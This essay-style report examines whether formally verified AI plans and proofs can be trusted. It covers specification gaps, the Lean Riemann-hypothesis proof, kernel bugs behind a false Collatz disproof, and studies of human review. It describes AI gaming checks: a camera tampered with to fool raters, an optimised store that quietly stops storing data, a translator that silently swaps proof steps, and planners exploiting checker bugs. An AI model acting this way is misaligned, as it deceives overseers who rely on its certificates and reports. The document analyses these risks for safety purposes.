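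Still, the study found no bugs in the protocols in more than eight months of searching. Protocols are hard to get right, and mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented protocol bugs, leaving errors where the verified code interacts with everything else. An AI system's plan would probably fail in similar places, such as where it relies on a gauge, a gate motor or another company's software. But the study covered only three prototypes and focused on their code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere.

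### World models written by AI

The developers of the three systems wrote their own models of the network and disk. An AI agent that meets a new situation every hour would need a new world model each time, and people could not write them all. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write them instead.

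In one part of the study, five AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tried to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models of the players, their possible actions and the results. Each made three attempts per game, for a total of 135. A mechanical audit then checked, for example, whether the probabilities added up to one and whether every action led somewhere. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference model for the game.

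A match did not require the same names or order, and the comparison covered only the first three moves. The average score was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). Most errors were additions. In one game, the description ruled out inventing new bids, but Claude Opus 5 allowed four levels where the reference had two, and its model grew to 101 states. A planner using that model would have been solving a different game. Newer models did not do better. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference once in 27 attempts, and the much older Llama 3.3 matched it nine times.

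Some of the other 106 models may still be useful. Two people can reasonably describe the same game in different detail, and the comparison counts some of those differences as errors. When all five systems disagreed with the reference on the same game, Djaffal and colleagues suspected that the description allowed several interpretations. They also switched off the systems' extended reasoning, and did not test whether the differences led to worse plans. But neither the audit nor a checklist of expected features, which all 135 models passed, could distinguish faithful models from unfaithful ones. For open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, most of the systems made the opposite mistake and left things out.

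### How small modelling errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give (1 − ε)ⁿ as a lower bound on the chance that a verified plan of *n* steps succeeds, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each step, given that it was right at every earlier one. The bound multiplies together the chances of being right at each step, so it falls quickly as plans get longer, even when ε is small.

| Steps | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
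|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.37 |

A model that is wrong about one step in a thousand guarantees only a 37 percent chance of success over 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99 percent, it could be wrong about only one step in 100,000 (ε of about 0.00001). A plan ten times as long needs an error rate about one-tenth as large for the same assurance.

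The true probability may be much higher. A plan can survive a modelling error, as when an unexpected storm arrives while the reservoir is low. Errors may also be correlated. If a gauge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty from the start and otherwise works perfectly, the model has a 0.999 probability of being right about all 1,000 steps.

But ε may also be much larger than it looks, because a planner does not choose its steps at random. Suppose it compares 1,000 possible actions, and the model is wrong about only one, which it rates as by far the best. The model's error rate across all the actions is 0.001, yet the planner picks the bad one every time. The agent that sped up the key-value store found an error of this kind, because its trick relied on the data being predictable. Engineers who estimate ε from ordinary operation may therefore get a figure that is far too low for an optimised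 plan. The true ε can also rise over time. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that works until a driver update leaves it with less memory.

Runtime assurance can limit the damage if the monitor also checks the model's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a design for self-driving cars in which the backup has to meet fewer requirements than the main system but also relies on fewer assumptions. This approach helps only with assumptions that a sensor can test.

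### When every reading looks right

A plan can go wrong even when the model predicts every sensor reading correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part predicts what the camera will show if the machinery carries out a given series of actions. People say whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the plan that should get the best rating.

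Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or alter the camera so it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would be accurate and would show nothing wrong.

A proof could make this worse. If the specification requires the camera to show a diamond at all times, a checker would rightly accept the plan that alters the camera. Likewise, if the reservoir's specification limits the gauge reading instead of the water level, a plan that lets silt jam the gauge at 60 would pass. To rule this out, the specification has to refer to the water level, and the world model has to describe how the gauge could give a wrong reading.

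More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors. But they doubt this would be enough against a system capable of very sophisticated plans, and they think it would be dangerous to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

They would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To predict the footage from an altered camera, the system must in some sense represent the alteration, but training it to report this is difficult. They can train it on simple cases where they know the answer, but at least two ways of answering would do equally well on those cases. The system might report what it represents as true, or it might predict what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and nobody can supply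 the right answer for those cases in training.

### What understanding the plan can expose

Anyone who had asked why the new key-value store was so fast would have learned that it no longer stored the data, and would have rejected it. Yet Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought to write down the requirement that it store data. People can often judge a particular case more easily than they can state the rule behind it. A manager may realise that large refunds need approval only when an agent first pays out more than a thousand. Understanding a plan can therefore expose a gap in the specification, because it shows a particular case to someone who can recognise what the specification left out.

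If an operator notices that a plan would flood the footpath and rejects it, the gap is still there, and the next plan may flood the footpath again unless someone adds a limit. With a limit of 20 units a day, the plan becomes 15, 20, 20, which reaches the limit two days in a row. If two wet days in a row weaken the riverbank, the operators have another gap to find.

Understanding helps less with the model gap, as when the engineers' inflow range left out the storm. An engineer could have understood exactly why Verdi's server erased its old data when it did, and approved, while sharing the assumption that the server would not crash at that moment. Fonseca and colleagues found the error because they knew how disks and networks fail. In the vault example, people could not follow the plan at all, so they had no chance to notice anything odd.

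People can also test a specification without understanding the plan. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that deliberately disables parts of a verified program and runs the verification again. If the program still passes, the specification may not cover what the disabled part did. The reservoir's operators could do something similar by running the checker on releases of 0, 50 and 5. The checker would accept them, which shows that nothing in the specification limits a single day's release, but somebody still has to know that this matters.

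### Where the gaps nearly vanish

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. The gaps are much smaller when what people want is already formal. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one programming language to another. The main requirement is that the new program behave like the old one, so nobody has to write down what the old one is for. The new program will reproduce any mistakes in the old one, but the owner already tolerates those.

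Chip design has a similar advantage. An engineer who wants a circuit to multiply 64-bit numbers can state the requirement in one line, and a proof can cover all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs. The manufacturer then builds the chip and controls its voltage and temperature so that its behavior matches the model, whereas in most other fields people have to fit the model to the world. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

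With a payment limit, the thing proved may come closest to the thing wanted. When a company lets an AI agent spend up to 2,000 euros from an account, the bank's records largely determine what the agent has spent, so there is little room for the model and the world to differ. If the bank refuses any payment that would exceed the limit, and the agent has no other way to commit the company's money, the company knows the most it can lose without understanding any of the purchases. It still has to check whether the purchases were worth making.

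## Whether the checker can be trusted: the evidence from mathematics

A bank can check a payment against a limit with one subtraction, but anyone who relies on a proof with millions of steps also relies on the software that checked it. Mathematicians have faced this problem for fifty years, and in 2026 it arose with their most famous open question.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, nearly a century after Kempe's mistaken proof. They used a computer to check more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to repeat by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had therefore accepted the theorem partly on evidence about a machine, much as physicists accept a reading from an instrument. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that "Simon says" counts as a step in a proof,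 and asked how an appeal to a computer differs.

### Lean and its kernel

Appel and Haken wrote their program for one proof. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof of any theorem, so its users have thousands of chances to find its mistakes.

In Lean, as in Agda, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Suppose *h* turns any proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that the number is even, and *k* is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. Then *h*(*k*) has the type "12 is even". Before accepting *h*(*k*), Lean has to check that *k* has the type that *h* takes as input.

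A small program called the *kernel* makes this check at every step. People, AI models and search programs can write proofs, and another part of Lean, the elaborator, turns what they write into complete expressions. Mistakes at either stage shouldn't matter, because the kernel checks the finished expression. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". De Moura created Lean and is chief architect at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it.

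Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines that human experts have reviewed. Lean lets people add axioms, or write "sorry" where a proof is missing, so a careful reader has Lean list everything a theorem assumes. For ordinary mathematics, the list contains just three standard axioms.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model, which by Alpöge's account "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In the announcement,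 Alpöge listed understanding the argument among the things still to do.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four.

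| Question | What could go wrong | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean? | A slip in the statement makes it mean something else | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or contain errors | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
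| Does the code prove that statement? | It proves a different one | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the kernel | The official kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate a bad statement. Someone might write in Lean that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it.

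Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read. It says that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. It has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. A mathematician who knows these conventions can read this one line and the definition of ζ to learn what the 17 million lines prove.

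Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records the results of the checks on the day of the release. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition of ζ. Lean's list of assumptions contained only the three standard axioms. By late evening in Europe, four checkers had accepted the proof.

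| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | The program that Lean normally uses | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | A separate checker written in the language Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | A checker with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | A checker that closely follows the official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |

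The exported proof is plain data, so it cannot run hidden code that interferes with the checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second set of checks at the University of Waterloo finished the next day without errors.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent based on the same family of models that helped to write the proof. This would be a serious weakness if everyone else had to rely on the agent's report, but Sutherland published the exported proof, a digital fingerprint for each file, and instructions for repeating the check on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory. A false report would have had to go unnoticed by dozens of people using their own machines.

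Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, that appeared at about the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Although anybody could read this draft, mathematicians had far better reason to believe the other proof, which nobody had read.

### The disproof that fooled two checkers

Four months earlier, the same two main checkers had accepted a false theorem. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it.

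De Moura attributes the error to how the kernel handled data types with a parameter that appears nowhere in their contents. When such a type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel built a simplified copy without the parameter and never checked the expression supplied for it. A suitable expression there let the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Anything follows from False, so the "disproof" didn't have to contain anything true about Collatz sequences.

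Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad expression, but Kumar's code bypassed the elaborator with a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel.

nanoda did not have this bug. It checked the parameter, but the version that Kumar used had an unrelated fault in how it handled expressions that extract one part of a larger object. The false proof had exactly such an expression in the one place that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and its developers had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

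On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) advise anyone who might receive a malicious proof to update nanoda as well as Lean. De Moura predicted that "this is going to keep happening," according to the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026).

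Earlier that month, Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). That bug could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so checking an exported proof separately was enough to stop it. The Collatz bug could still be exploited through an exported proof, and only a second checker without a matching flaw could have caught it.

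Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a spike of bugs in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a bug in the part of Rocq (formerly Coq) that rejects functions that might never stop. Rocq needs this check because its proofs are programs. Without it, someone could write a function that is declared to return a proof of 0 = 1 but only calls itself forever, and Rocq would accept it as a proof.

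To decide whether functions stop, the test must identify which of their inputs stay the same from call to call. It checked only functions that call themselves. If two functions called each other and neither called itself, it treated every input as fixed, even one that grew with each call. VulnCheck credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with discovering the bug, which affects versions from 8.20 up to, but not including, 9.2.0, which Rocq Prover (2026) released on 27 March. A second VulnCheck advisory concerns a bug in how Rocq checks *universes*, the levels that stop a type from containing itself. This bug had no fix when VulnCheck published the advisory, and Rocq's own list of assumptions showed nothing wrong with a proof that exploited it.

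### More checkers, and checkers with proofs

If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. This is a reasonable estimate for honest mistakes. But someone searching for a false proof needs only one bug in each checker and a way to trigger both at once, as the Collatz disproof did. A second checker may come closer to doubling that person's work than to multiplying it by a thousand.

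Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worth having. Paulson, the builder of proof assistants who answered Fetzer, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down. Two days later de Moura reported something close to a counterexample. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the further bugs that the system found. Although these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that someone was passing off as real, they are the kind that a second checker is meant to catch.

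A second proof checker has to be designed independently of the first to catch errors in the first one's design. lean4lean shared the Collatz bug with Lean's official checker because its developer had copied that part of the official design.

Paulson's remedy is a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the bug was in those rules. Other systems, such as HOL Light, start from a handful of basic principles and derive the rest as theorems. That takes a lot of work, but a mistake in a derivation can't make the system accept something false. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify their kernel's logic, so they seem to agree with at least part of the criticism.

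They responded mainly by proving things about the checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, first tried a checker that would justify every step in set theory as it ran. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. The alternative was to prove once and for all that a checker never accepts a false theorem. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces such a checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved sound under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means people can read the accepted definitions and theorems as statements about sets, and all the theorems are true when read that way, so 0 = 1 can't be among them.

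This proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system this powerful cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let an invalid proof through. Con-leche also still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

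Speed is no longer a reason to skip these checks, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with fewer instructions than the official kernel. The size of a proof might be a reason, though. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the check had to wait until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the present way of using outside checkers won't scale that far. If only a few companies can afford to run a check, everyone else will again have to take someone's word for the result.

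Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But an AI planner that is rewarded more when its plan passes has the same incentive to exploit the checker as the Collatz proof's author, and people who rely on its certificates should expect it to find any weakness that is easier to exploit than the task is to do. A company that writes its own plan checker may have only one, which nobody but the planner tries to break, whereas Lean had dozens of checkers and a public eager to break them.

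### When the Lean code and the paper differ

Even a perfect checker verifies only the formal proof, not the text that comes with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary in the middle. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw a paper and Lean code side by side could easily assume that the code certified the paper.

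Another mismatch, which is harder to spot, occurs when a valid Lean proof is translated from a written proof that is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to turn into Lean a written proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The theorem is true, but the written proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

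They found the same kind of substitution in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma bounds a function after an operation, *N*⁻¹, that undoes a kind of differentiation. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest size that *F* and its derivatives up to order *m* can reach. The paper and the Lean code then say, respectively,

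‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ and ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅,

where *C* and *K* don't depend on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative. Elsewhere the Lean proof replaces a bound on the pressure with a different bound, and reaches it by a different argument. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each discrepancy in about three minutes, though checking them by hand took Bastounis and colleagues much longer.

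Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. They object that readers will treat the code as a check of the paper's lemmas, which it isn't. An AI system told to translate a proof until Lean accepts it has an incentive to repair or replace any step that doesn't work, and the test doesn't reward it for keeping the original reasoning.

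Likewise, a verified plan that comes with a written rationale would pass its check even if the rationale were wrong or, like the summaries in the loan experiment, hid the real reasons.

### What mathematicians still want from a proof

Few people now doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but there is disagreement about what mathematicians have gained. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician could in principle work through a proof alone and be convinced without trusting anyone. They think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want a proof to be.

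Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes the point more personally in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the website Proofs and Prompts. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority and wouldn't claim to know the results without having studied them. In an example Friedman borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice tries to picture a third crossing, fails, and through that failure comes to see why there isn't one. A certificate would settle the doubt without giving the person that experience.

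Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, so "authority" isn't quite the right word for it. Simon the Martian offered no check that others could repeat. But most mathematicians won't repeat this one, and for them Friedman's description is fair.

The best-known protest came before the Riemann proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal argue that solving problems is only a tool and proxy for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because nobody could solve it without new ideas, which others then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. They don't dispute the true-or-false answers that AI supplies, but fear that a rapid supply of them could damage the field that produces such ideas. De Millo and colleagues had argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through this kind of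 discussion, but mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day and have barely started to discuss it.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages by many mathematicians, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks formally verified proofs add to the tools available, and that people can choose which proofs are worth understanding. In the same piece, another mathematician, Levent Doğan, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds it odd to blame machines for producing results quickly when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for doing the same.

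On this view the explanation can come later, and there is some evidence that it will. By 25 November there was a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein checked that too. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that how comprehensible a proof is depends largely on its size once it has been rewritten using familiar ideas, so compression may make the proof easier to understand. But 76,000 lines of code is still a lot to understand. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide relied on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

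Both sides can be right, because mathematicians had excellent grounds to believe the theorem before anyone could explain it, but they need the explanation for other things, such as teaching students or working on the next problem. So the Riemann case supports relying on a guarantee alone when people only need to know whether a precise statement is true.

### A theorem claims less than a plan does

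Delegating a decision is rarely like relying on a verified proof. The whole result of the Riemann proof is the one line about ζ(*s*). A bizarre route through the proof's 17 million lines affects nobody, and mathematicians can use the theorem without reading them. But people carry out the steps of a plan, and a strange step has its effects whether or not anyone has read it. The comparison holds only if the plan's constraints cover every effect that matters, which they seldom do.

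A mistake in the statement can also show up as a failure to prove it. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group appears in a certain list. About 5,600 lines of code define the list, and Buzzard has met nobody who has checked all the definitions carefully. He says that by far the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of the groups had been defined wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof would exist.

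A mistake that made the list too broad could still go undetected, because it would make the theorem easier to prove. Similarly, a forgotten constraint always makes a plan's specification easier to satisfy, as the missing limit on the reservoir's daily releases did. It never makes a good plan fail, so it doesn't produce a failure that someone might investigate.

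## Whether human understanding catches bad plans

A check doesn't test for a constraint that people forgot to specify, so they usually have to find the omission by looking at the plan itself. The operator who thought of the footpath and the nurse who thought of the blood supply both did this, but those examples are invented, and real reviewers may do much worse. Researchers have built programs that explain plans and have run many experiments on whether explanations help people reject an AI system's mistakes.

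### Why this step and not that one

People who ask about a plan usually have an alternative in mind. According to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 89.9 percent of the 168 questions users asked in one study amounted to "Why A rather than B?" about a particular part of the plan.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, propose answering such questions by running the planner again with the user's alternative. In their example, two rovers have to collect rock and soil samples, photograph a target and transmit the results. The first plan takes 53 units of time and has Rover0 collect the rock. To show why Rover1 doesn't do this, Fox and colleagues remove Rover0's option to collect it and run the planner again. The new plan takes 63 units, and Rover1 does all the work.

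A user might then ask why Rover0 does nothing. When Fox and colleagues required it to do something, the planner added a pointless trip. When they required it to achieve a goal without collecting the rock, the planner found no plan, because Rover0 can't reach the soil and only Rover1 has a suitable camera. The user would have to work out that reason from the problem description, because rerunning the planner shows only how much worse an alternative would be.

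The reservoir's operators could use the same method. With electricity worth 30, 50 and 40 euros per unit on the three days, the planner proposes releases of 0, 50 and 5. An operator asks why it doesn't release 20 on day two. With that release fixed, the best plan is 0, 20 and 35, which earns 2,400 euros instead of 2,700. She now knows that the large release is meant to earn income, not to make room for a storm, which she could not have learned from the certificate. But the alternative also floods the footpath, because it releases 35 units on day three. She can't learn about the path from the comparison, and if she already knew about it, she could have objected to the release of 50 without asking.

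Such comparisons also depend on how well the planner searches. Many planners stop at any reasonably good plan, so a worse second plan may show only that the planner did not find a better one.

### Correcting the person's model

A plan can look wrong to someone because their model of the task differs from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model. In the paper's example, a robot moves a block to another place by picking it up, tucking in its arm, moving and putting the block down. Someone who doesn't know that the robot may topple if it moves with its arm out will think tucking the arm is a waste of time. The explanation is a single fact, that moving requires a tucked arm.

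An explanation is complete if the plan is then the best one available in the person's corrected model. If *M* is that model and C(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in it, the requirement is

C(π, *M*) ≤ C(π′, *M*) for every plan π′.

The person expected a plan with three actions, but the robot's plan has four. Once the person knows about the arm, they can see that the three-action plan won't work and that four is the minimum.

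The robot also has to lower its body before it moves, but this is left out of the explanation because tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. The shortest complete explanation is easy to absorb, but it can leave the person with a wrong idea that matters for the next plan. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define longer explanations that stay complete whatever the person learns later. All their methods assume that the planner has access to the person's model and that the person can find the best plan as well as the planner can. The second assumption fails for any plan too complicated for people to follow.

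In a 2018 study with the same main title, the researchers asked each of 22 people to explain twelve routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on the map. Those who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference, while those who had to mark as little as possible mostly chose the shortest complete explanation. This part of the study shows that people explain plans much as the method does, but it doesn't test whether such explanations help anyone spot a bad plan.

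Such explanations could even make a bad plan harder to catch. The method succeeds when the person comes to agree with the planner, but sometimes the person is right. A hydrologist who expects more rain than the planner's model allows for should not give up that belief just because the plan makes sense without it. Chakraborti and colleagues do let the person dispute a correction and have the planner's model changed instead. They also permit only corrections that match the planner's model. Without this rule, a planner could justify almost any route by falsely telling the person that the others were blocked.

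### When an explanation only raises acceptance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested AI explanations on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84 percent of the time, close to people's accuracy on their own, so that nobody could do well just by deferring to it.

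| Who judged the beer reviews | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was | 89% |
| People who also saw the words that most influenced the AI | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve the results further. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

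Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Having a researcher choose the highlighted passages by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either, which suggests that better-written explanations would not have solved the problem.

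### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations helped people reject wrong answers in maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people mazes with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion that was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and that path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

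In the first experiment, with 340 people, seeing the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, on a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is much less work than solving a maze that large, but it saves little effort in a small one.

Another group got the same path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The words contained all the information needed to find the mistake, but following them took too much effort. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

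In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But a program had already found the mistake for them, and automatic checkers are good at catching errors as clear-cut as a path through a wall. The experiments therefore show how to help people do part of a checker's job, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people notice problems that a checker can't detect.

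*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld sorted earlier results by whether the explanation made checking possible and whether people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone.

| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Results | People with AI did better than either alone |
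|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, but they also did so without the explanation |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five results, all from mazes or questions with definite answers. Fok and Weld also judged for themselves which explanations made checking possible. In the maze experiments, written directions made checking possible and still didn't help. This supports a slightly different version of their claim, which they also discuss, that an explanation has to make checking much easier.

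Fok and Weld make one exception, for explanations that reveal a problem even when a person cannot check the answer. If an AI says that a scan shows lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to reject the answer. The nurse likewise noticed a problem from the reason for the Friday operations, although she could not check the whole schedule. Fok and Weld think such explanations are rare, because AI systems often make bad decisions for believable reasons.

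They also suggest a maze problem closer to planning, in which people must pick the nearest of three exits. They predict, but have not tested, that drawing the path to the AI's choice would not help much, while drawing the shortest path to each exit would. If they are right, people judging whether a plan is the best available need to see the alternatives, as Fox and colleagues' method allows.

### The average effect of adding a person

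Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 experimental results in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Their *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. In both papers, they measure each effect by Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
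|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. So when the AI is better than the person, adding the person tends to make the result worse. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

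The newer analysis also found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This may have the same cause as Bansal and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they become worse at noticing its mistakes.

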